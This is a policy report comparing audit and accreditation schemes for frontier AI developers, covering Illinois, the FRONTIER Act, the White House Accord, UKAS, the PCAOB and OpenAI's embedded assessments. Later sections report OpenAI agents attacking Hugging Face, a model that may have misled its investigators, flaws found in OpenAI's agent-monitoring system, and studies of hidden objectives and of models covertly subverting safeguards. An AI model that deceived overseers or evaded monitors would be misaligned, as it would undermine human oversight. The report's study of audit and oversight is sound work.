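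The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote. If the bill became law, Illinois might accept compliance with it instead of the state act, but only if the federal audits and incident reports were at least substantially equivalent to the state's. This would not matter if Congress overrode the state laws.

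### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

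Meta signed the Accord even though it has not signed the EU's Code of Practice. Judging by what the companies and the White House have announced, the Accord is much less demanding than the Code. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the Code, are not among the Accord's six signatories.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and set dates for several of the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's statement on the meeting, which included these milestones:

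- **By 31 December 2026**, each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety".
- **By the same date**, the companies would announce how they planned to introduce technical controls that keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027**, they would have minimum internal standards for their controls.
- **Also by 31 January**, each company would "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance with the Accord.

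According to a longer quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the technical controls would monitor the alignment of models in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity.

The auditors are supposed to be in place a month before the minimum standards, so until February they might have only each developer's existing framework to audit against. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share one set of minimum standards or each write their own. Separate standards would make the auditors' reports hard to compare.

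The internal team and the board committee are first-party checks in ISO's terms, even if the committee's members are independent directors. Only the external auditor could be a third party, but the announced promises include no test of its independence or competence and no commitment to publish its findings.

If the companies keep to the Accord's December timetable, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. The auditors could use that year to develop methods and learn what access they need.

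### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Is an audit compulsory? | Who approves auditors? | What do they examine? | Who sees the result? | What follows failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Compliance with the framework and related duties, and internal controls | The public and officials, with redactions | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
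| New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody | No required audit | No required report | No audit to fail |
| Virginia SB 384 / HB 797 | No, the act only orders a study | Undecided; the study may consider state licensing | Possibly whether models and applications meet injury-prevention standards | Undecided | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, every year | CAISI, for IVOs | Whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it | CAISI receives the IVOs' audits | Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that poses imminent catastrophic risk |
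| White House Accord | No, but signatories have promised one | Nobody; each company hires its own | "Model safety", with minimum standards still to come | No announced duty to publish | No legal penalty |

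## How are accreditation bodies structured, and who checks them?

Illinois will require audits from 2028 but has not assigned anyone to approve the auditors. In other fields, a national accreditation body, a statutory board, a government agency or the owner of the scheme approves them. These bodies differ in who pays them, what they can do to a poor auditor and how anyone would find out if they did their job badly.

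### How an accreditation works

A British firm that wants accreditation to certify AI management systems applies to UKAS, the national accreditation body, and names the kinds of certification it wants to offer. UKAS estimates the work involved, chooses an assessment team and reviews the firm's documents, sometimes after a preliminary visit.

UKAS (2022) describes the main assessment, in which the team interviews managers and examines the firm's records in two ways. A "vertical" assessment follows one job from the first contract to the final certificate, while a "horizontal" one examines a single procedure, such as complaint handling, across many jobs.

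The team also watches the firm's auditors at work on a client's premises, which UKAS calls witnessing. The team can learn things this way that it couldn't learn from a manual, such as whether an auditor notices that a client's answer makes no sense. But the auditors know that UKAS is watching, so it probably sees something closer to their best work than their usual work.

If the team finds problems, the firm has about 12 weeks to provide evidence that it has fixed them, according to UKAS's *Gain accreditation*. The team then makes a recommendation, but someone at UKAS who took no part in the assessment makes the decision. UKAS's *The Accreditation Decision-Making Process* explains that this person checks whether the assessment was competent, fair and consistent and whether the records support the recommendation. Richard McFarlane, a technical manager at UKAS, says this step can be slow because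 the decision-maker may need more information from the team. UKAS omits this step only for straightforward surveillance visits.

Accreditation runs in four-year cycles, with surveillance during each cycle and a full reassessment before renewal. A firm that wants to offer a new kind of certification has to apply to extend its scope. If a firm stops meeting the requirements, UKAS can reduce the scope of its accreditation, suspend it or withdraw it. After a withdrawal, the firm's clients need another certifier to keep an accredited certificate, even if they did nothing wrong.

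### The standards behind it

ISO/IEC 17011 is the standard for accreditation bodies. It requires them to keep the people who assess apart from those who decide, and it forbids them to offer the services they accredit or to advise applicants. Assessors follow other standards, depending on their work:

| Standard | Who follows it | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A firm that certifies how a developer organises its AI work |
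| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers of AI management systems, in addition to 17021-1 | The same firm, which must also show that its auditors understand AI |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A firm that certifies an AI product |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgement | An inspector who examines the security of a data centre |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A laboratory that measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests |

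Checking a safety framework can span several rows, since an assessor might test a model, inspect its security and audit the company's procedures. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17029, covers bodies that verify or validate claims, and may be the closest match for confirming that a developer did what it promised. UKAS is using ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard in the first row, for its work on AI management systems.

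### National accreditors and their foreign peers

UKAS is a non-profit company that works under a memorandum of understanding with Britain's Department for Business and Trade. The department sets UKAS's annual priorities and the overall policy on accreditation, according to guidance from the UK government (2026). UKAS gets most of its money from fees paid by the organisations it assesses.

Certifiers pay UKAS to accredit them, which looks like the conflict of interest auditors have with their clients. Britain reduces this conflict by giving UKAS no domestic rival, so a certifier that finds UKAS too strict can't pay a more lenient British accreditor instead. The guidance treats accreditation as an activity of public authorities, which do not compete with one another.

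In the United States, by contrast, several organisations accredit certifiers and laboratories, including ANAB, which belongs to the private American National Standards Institute. An American certifier can therefore look for a lenient accreditor, much as a developer could look for a lenient regulator in Hadfield and Clark's scheme.

Accreditors from other countries check UKAS and ANAB through peer evaluation, which also supports international recognition of their work. European accreditors evaluated UKAS in 2021 and raised some issues. UKAS submitted evidence that it was addressing them, and a separate council was to decide whether to renew UKAS's status. The Big Red Guide, a trade site for the fire safety industry, quotes the evaluators as "very much impressed" with the staff's expertise.

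Foreign accreditors know the work well, and they have a reason to be strict because their own countries may have to accept the resulting certificates. But other accreditors will soon be evaluating them, which may make them more lenient. The published praise for UKAS is mostly about its staff, data management and decision-making, and none of it shows whether the certifiers that UKAS accredits catch bad companies.

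American accounting firms used to review one another too. Around the time the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Deloitte completed a favourable review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* recounts that Andersen had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. Peer review among accounting firms was probably weaker than peer evaluation among accreditors, since the firms belonged to one small national industry. Still, Congress decided auditors needed a different kind of overseer.

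### A board that inspects auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. It is legally a non-profit corporation rather than a government agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints its five members after consulting the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve. Exactly two members must be current or former certified public accountants. All five work full-time and may not receive money from an accounting firm, except for fixed retirement payments.

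The board registers the firms that audit public companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms and punishes violations. UKAS, by contrast, doesn't write the standards it applies, and its strongest penalty is to withdraw accreditation.

The PCAOB also depends less on the audit firms it judges, which can't punish it for a harsh report by taking their business elsewhere. For 2026, it budgeted for a support fee of $306 million, with $280.3 million coming from public companies and the rest from brokers and dealers, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*.

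Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. They mostly choose audits that look risky, and choose some at random. They check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If it didn't, the audit has a "Part I.A" deficiency. The deficiency concerns the auditor's work, so the company's accounts may still be correct.

Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such deficiencies at the six largest firms:

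| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms often do worse. The PCAOB expected an overall deficiency rate of 39% for 2024, and 61% among firms that it inspects every three years and that are outside the global networks. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports faults in 66% of the brokerage audits inspected in 2025. These figures probably overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors look for risky ones. Even so, financial auditing has these faults despite settled standards, professional exams and two decades of inspections, so there is little reason to assume that new AI audit firms will do better if no one checks their completed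 audits.

### Can the inspection results be trusted?

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) says the regulator may instead have become more lenient. If earlier trends had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that random variation produced the fall.

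Before the board published these results, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the board's budget and made it reduce its staff. Audit firms see a draft of each inspection report and have 30 days to contest the findings. The final reports for Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May 2026, but EY's is dated 22 July. According to the post, it is plausible that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that inspectors had proposed.

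The post presents this as speculation, and the statistics don't show whether it is true. The 1-in-14,000 figure only makes luck unlikely. Inspectors could also have chosen less risky audits in 2025, which would lower the rate without interference or better auditing. Results also improved sharply at BDO and Grant Thornton, which have less political influence than the Big Four. That could mean that auditing improved or that the regulator became more lenient with everyone. The law keeps the draft reports confidential, so the public can't compare them with the final ones.

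Other signs of weaker oversight are easier to verify. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and that penalties halved to about $17.6 million. In June 2025, the board narrowly escaped abolition when the Senate parliamentarian struck the provision that would have eliminated it from a budget bill, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, reports that the SEC then approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The board has since approved a $350 million budget for 2027 and plans to overhaul its inspections to find poor audits faster, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. The SEC still has to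 approve that budget.

Sarbanes-Oxley allowed the SEC to remove board members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The board's funding protects it from the firms it inspects, but it has much less protection from the government.

### Government designation and the PIP breast implants

A government agency can also approve assessors directly, as OSHA does for electrical laboratories and as California plans to do for IVOs. An agency can give its decisions legal force without creating a new institution. Legislators and courts oversee the agency, but they rarely have the expertise to notice when it approves a bad assessor.

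In Europe, national authorities designate the notified bodies that assess medical devices. One of these, the German company TÜV Rheinland, assessed the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) from 1997. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, and staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often, and PIP's founder later went to prison.

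A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it could have discovered the fraud from PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to do more only when they had evidence that a device might not comply. Under those rules, a notified body could follow the required procedure and still miss a fraud for years. In 2021, however, an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

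The reforms changed both levels of checking. In 2013, the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years. It also arranged for experts from the Commission and other member states to help national authorities assess notified bodies. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation made unannounced visits compulsory, but only once every five years, and required notified bodies to test samples.

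Stricter checks on notified bodies also made them scarcer. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to move many older devices to the new rules, partly because notified bodies couldn't handle the work in time. An AI accreditor that suddenly raised its requirements could cause a similar backlog, and the delay would be worse for products that developers replace every few months.

An AI developer could prepare for an announced audit much as PIP did, by tidying its test records. Auditors could look for an equivalent of PIP's invoices, such as computing logs. A developer that claims to have spent three weeks testing a model should have logs that match, and the safety team that wrote the test report may not control them.

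### When the scheme owner picks the assessors

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. AIUC also accredits the firms that audit against the standard and runs the technical tests itself. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, reports that AIUC gave it provisional status in the summer of 2026, then watched it audit Cresta, a company that sells AI for customer service. Sensiba announced its full accreditation on 4 November.

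This arrangement is fast, and central testing should make results more comparable than if every auditor designed its own tests. But an accreditor under ISO/IEC 17011 couldn't also perform part of the assessment, because it would then be judging work it had helped to do. If AIUC's tests miss a serious flaw, the company that wrote the standard and approved the auditor would also have to admit the failure. Insurance could supply some discipline if AIUC or its partners had to pay for the resulting harm.

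| | National body (UKAS) | Statutory board (PCAOB) | Government agency | Scheme owner (AIUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | A non-profit company, with priorities set by a government department | Five full-time members appointed by the SEC | Public officials | A private company |
| Who pays? | Mainly the organisations it assesses | Mainly public companies | Taxpayers, sometimes with fees from applicants | The company and its customers |
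| What can it do to a poor assessor? | Suspend or withdraw accreditation | Fine it, restrict it or remove it from the register | Suspend or end its designation | End its accreditation for that scheme |
| Who checks it? | Foreign accreditors and its sponsor department | The SEC | Legislators and courts | No outside overseer in Sensiba's account |

The PCAOB's structure is the strongest of the four for detecting poor audits, because its inspectors re-examine finished audits. UKAS watches audits in progress, and an agency that only reviews applications doesn't examine any audits. Frontier AI has so few audits that an inspector could re-examine most of them.

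### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes giving several of these jobs to a new federal clearinghouse. It would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers that opted in. Those developers would pay fees to finance the auditors. The clearinghouse would also support new auditing firms, which would otherwise struggle to enter a market where a few large developers are the only customers.

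Anthropic has called for something similar. Its policy framework supports licensing evaluators and pooling their funding, as Fathom reports in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

Under neutral assignment, the developer doesn't choose its next auditor, so an auditor has less to gain from pleasing it. A field trial with pollution auditors in India offers some support for changing who selects and pays auditors. But joining the clearinghouse and paying its fees are optional, so a developer that expects a bad report can decline, unless a law, an insurer or a major customer makes joining worthwhile.

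The clearinghouse would also have great power over auditors, since it would both accredit them and assign their work. An auditor with unorthodox but better methods might hesitate to challenge it. An appeals process outside the clearinghouse would help, as would requiring it to assign work by published criteria or by lottery among qualified firms.

Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors subject to oversight, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies.

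Their diagnosis also counts against their remedy. The clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, and the PCAOB's experience suggests that even a separate institution funded by its own fees isn't safe from political pressure. The SEC could still replace the PCAOB's members and cut its budget. Fixed terms, a budget set several years ahead and a duty to publish all changes to draft findings would make interference harder to carry out or easier to see.

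### Should industry have seats on the board?

An AI accreditation board needs people who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the developers. The usual argument for industry seats is that a board without them would write requirements that are impractical or easy to evade. The argument against is that developers would write requirements they already meet.

Sarbanes-Oxley offers a compromise by giving people with industry experience a fixed minority of board seats and requiring them to leave the industry first. Its rule on payments would need to be stricter for AI. A retired accountant's fixed pension doesn't grow when the old firm does well, but a former AI researcher may own shares in a developer that are worth more if its next model passes. The researcher should have to sell those shares before joining the board.

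Current employees of developers could still advise the board without voting, as they may in California's working groups. Audit firms benefit from long, compulsory audits and from entry requirements that keep out rivals, so a board that excluded developers but gave auditors a majority would still have a conflict of interest.

### Accrediting firms or people

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government chose to start with individual professionals rather than accredit firms or certify their processes. A consortium is developing a code of ethics and a skills framework, and techUK, a trade association, leads its industry advisory group. The consortium will also list the information assessors need for different jobs. Any professional certificate or register may begin with auditors, because auditing is one of the more mature parts of the field.

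The government's model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which defines what professionals in different security specialisms should know. AI assurance lacks comparable training. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train their own auditors because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. The government has also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, and applications are due to open in spring 2026.

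The roadmap's case against certifying processes is based partly on experience in cybersecurity. Certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and the cost deterred many firms. A certified process is also harder to update when a better one appears.

Certifying individual auditors first makes sense for a young field, because their skills remain useful when methods change and they can take a certificate to a new employer. But no individual can audit a frontier developer alone. The work needs specialists in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning, as well as secure premises and enough money to turn down a client. A personal certificate also does little to stop a firm from pressing a well-qualified employee to soften a report.

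Firm accreditation has the opposite weakness, because a small evaluator could keep its accreditation until the next surveillance visit even after losing the two people who made it competent. An accreditor could reduce that risk by approving a firm only for named fields, requiring at least one certified specialist in each, and requiring the firm to report departures within days.

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for *Going pro?* and found broad agreement that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience in managing risk. The interviewees disagreed about how to apply these requirements and who should accredit or certify assessors. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. This suits frontier AI because someone who can audit a hiring tool may know nothing about biological weapons.

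### Accrediting competence without settled methods

An accreditor can easily check whether a laboratory follows its written method, but for AI it is harder to establish whether the method measures what matters. AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR that evaluation science is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to make results informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluations become less accurate as they expand from single models to groups of interacting agents.

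*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim et al., 2024) argues that writing fixed standards under these conditions can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and people ignore them. It proposes a permanent board that would develop auditing methods and standards and revise them as AI changes. Some people Groves and colleagues interviewed also worried that standards can limit what an assessor examines.

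A standing board would be better than a fixed text, but it can only revise methods sensibly if it learns which ones failed. For that, it would need access to finished audits and incident reports, as the PCAOB has through its inspections. It would also have to say openly when no adequate method exists. Otherwise, auditors would have a reason to apply a poor method and cite the board's approval.

For now, accreditors could limit the scope of what they approve. An auditor can already show that it knows how to check whether a developer ran its promised tests on time. It would need separate accreditation to judge whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, which an accreditor might reasonably refuse to offer until different assessors get similar results from the same model.

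Testing laboratories already undergo comparisons of this kind, called proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same sample. For AI, an accreditor could give evaluators a model with a hidden flaw and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. An accreditor using such a test would have to give every applicant the same access, or the results would reflect access as much as skill. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so passing would be better evidence of basic competence than of the ability to judge whether a frontier model is safe.

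## What can an assessor establish about a safety framework?

An accredited assessor could certify four things about a safety framework: that it exists and is complete, that its content is adequate, that the developer follows it, or that following it keeps risk low. A buyer who sees a certificate will probably assume the last, which is the hardest to establish.

### Four claims

To certify that a framework exists and is complete, an assessor needs the document and a list of what it must contain, such as the one in California's SB 53. Two assessors with the same list should nearly always agree.

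Deciding whether a framework is adequate takes judgement, because the assessor has to decide whether the thresholds come early enough and whether the safeguards match the danger. Evidence could include expert opinion, other developers' frameworks and research on how attackers behave. But without an agreed standard, two competent assessors could read the same evidence and disagree.

To establish whether a developer has followed its framework, an assessor needs test records, computing logs, release decisions and interviews with staff. An assessment that covers only this question is a compliance review, and Illinois will require something close to one from 2028. An assessor with good access can often be more confident about compliance than about adequacy, because the framework itself supplies the criteria for compliance. The main risk is that the developer broke a commitment somewhere the assessor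 didn't look.

The claim that following the framework keeps risk low is partly a prediction. It is true only if the framework covers the right dangers, the tests detect them, and the safeguards work against attackers and models that may not exist yet. A few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that either a developer or a private regulator is keeping risk low.

A buyer who wants to conclude that a developer is safe needs all four claims to be true, so doubt about any one of them lowers the overall probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assessor is 99% sure that the framework is complete, 70% sure that a complete framework like this one is adequate, 90% sure that the developer follows it, and 80% sure that an adequate framework, properly followed, keeps risk low. The chance that all four hold is 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 50%. A certificate of completeness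 can therefore be accurate and still leave the buyer unsure whether the developer is safe.

An assessment can also be accurate but too narrow to do much good. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that mandated audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too limited to change employers' behaviour much.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

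*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for examining the developers of the most capable models. It defines frontier AI auditing as third parties verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep, secure access to information that the public can't see. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. This scope is much broader than SB 53's list of catastrophic risks.

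The plan treats the whole company as the thing to audit, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the well-behaved public model while the company runs a riskier one internally.
- The company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the test.
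- Each component is safe alone, but software that chains many of the model's actions together produces something harmful.
- The public service is secure, but thieves can steal the model through weaker internal systems and run it without its safeguards.

An audit can rule out more of these errors if it has more time and access. The plan therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time | Typical access | What the audit can still miss | Estimated cost |
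|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
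| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related communications; any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; hardware samples; unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

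At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, reads the records of release decisions and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. That should expose a company that showed only its most flattering results. At AAL-3, the auditor also tracks computing power to find large training runs that the company never mentioned. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company is actively trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think this level might be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

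"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) argues that every frontier developer should undergo at least an audit at AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), and that the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2. It projects that AAL-2 will be practical by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment begins soon. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

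Contributors to the plan work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could sell or perform these audits, though not every listed author necessarily agrees with every claim. The contributors' stake in auditing is a reason for caution about how much of it they recommend, but less of a reason to doubt their lists of what each level would miss, since those lists make the audits look worse.

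A higher assurance level means that the auditor relies less on the company's word, not that the company met a more demanding standard. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer follows a framework with dangerously high thresholds, so a certificate should state both the assurance level and the standard.

### Auditing one commitment

Suppose a developer's framework promises not to deploy any model above threshold X without safeguard Y. Threshold X is a score of 60% on a test of whether the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Safeguard Y is a filter that blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests. An auditor working at roughly AAL-2 has to find out whether the developer kept this promise in 2026. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

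The auditor first settles the criteria, beginning with which version of the framework was in force on each date. The auditor also needs a definition of "deploy", which might include an early preview for business partners or use by the developer's own staff. If the framework doesn't define the word, the auditor should get the developer's interpretation in writing before examining the records. Otherwise, the developer could later choose whichever interpretation excuses a lapse.

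Next, the auditor needs a list of every deployment that year. The safety team can provide one, but the auditor should compare it with billing records and computing logs that other departments keep. Suppose the lists agree on 40 deployments, of which six scored above 60%. For each of the six, the auditor establishes when the developer got the test result, when it switched on the filter and when the first outsider could use the model. The developer kept its promise if, in each case, it switched on the filter before any outsider could use the model.

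Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down. For example, a record might show that a model scored 58% but omit that it scored 63% the day before and that somebody then changed the settings. The assessor should talk to engineers, safety staff and product managers separately, and ask each who could have stopped the release and whether anyone tried.

The auditor also has reason to check the 34 deployments below the threshold, since a weak test could have scored a dangerous model too low. Suppose three of them had weak tests and the auditor examines 12 of the 34 at random. The chance of missing all three is (22 × 21 × 20) ÷ (34 × 33 × 32), or about 26%. Getting that chance below 5% would require examining 21 deployments. The auditor could sensibly examine every model that scored just under 60% and sample the rest, much as PCAOB inspectors concentrate on audits that look risky.

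The auditor then retests some models with their filters off, using its own questions on a system that the developer can't watch. It also tests the filter by sending 300 dangerous requests. A filter that let through 1% of such requests would still block all 300 about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If the filter blocks all 300, the auditor can therefore be about 95% confident that it blocks at least 99% of similar requests. Real attackers will look for different kinds of requests, and the result is much weaker evidence that the filter would block those.

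Suppose the auditor finds one lapse, an early preview for two business partners. It might write:

> In 2026, the developer kept this commitment, as stated in version 3.2 of its framework, except that it gave two partners access to one model four days before safeguard Y was active. We examined all six deployments above threshold X and 12 of the 34 below it. We did not examine models that only the developer's staff used. We express no opinion on whether threshold X is low enough or whether safeguard Y would stop attack methods we did not test.

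This is a qualified conclusion, meaning that it has a stated exception. If the developer had refused without good reason to hand over its billing records, Brundage and colleagues would want the auditor to count the refusal against the developer (an "adverse inference"), as they say auditors in other fields do.

A developer with a four-day lapse and one with a perfect record could display the same trustmark. To tell them apart, a buyer would need a link from the trustmark to the auditor's conclusion.

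### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best-known outside inquiry at a frontier developer so far had much less time than this. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, then extended this to six.

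They had to make sense of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. Three people working six eight-hour days would each have had to read about eight messages a minute, so they delegated most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), citing TIME, reports that this took about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. The credits were worth as much as an entire AAL-1 audit in the estimate above.

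Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. He said the AI's analyses often lacked key details, were wrong or sounded too confident. A version of the model the investigators used had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. TNW points out that the company under investigation also made the AI tool and funded the work.

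An auditor could reduce this problem by using another developer's model to read the messages, or by having people check a random sample of the AI's summaries against the originals. The second method would at least give the auditor an error rate to report.

METR was investigating an incident, so it didn't have to establish whether OpenAI generally followed its safety framework. Still, incidents are among the few direct tests of whether a developer's precautions keep risk low, and a single serious failure can be more informative than many successful audits.

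Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research also sent one researcher each to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers couldn't know whether it left out anything important.

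### The assessors OpenAI admitted in November

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limits |
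|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and results, monitoring records | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One training run in the first phase |
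| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, in terms that remain vague | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work looks more like consultancy than third-party assessment. In ISO's terms, it would be first-party if OpenAI controls the work.

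Apollo Research has the largest task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether training rewards a model for subverting safeguards on itself or its successors, and whether tests can provoke such behaviour. They will also investigate whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

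If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts an Apollo researcher, the researcher has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with the employee. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

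*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the non-profit research lab Transluce, sets out unusually clear terms. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

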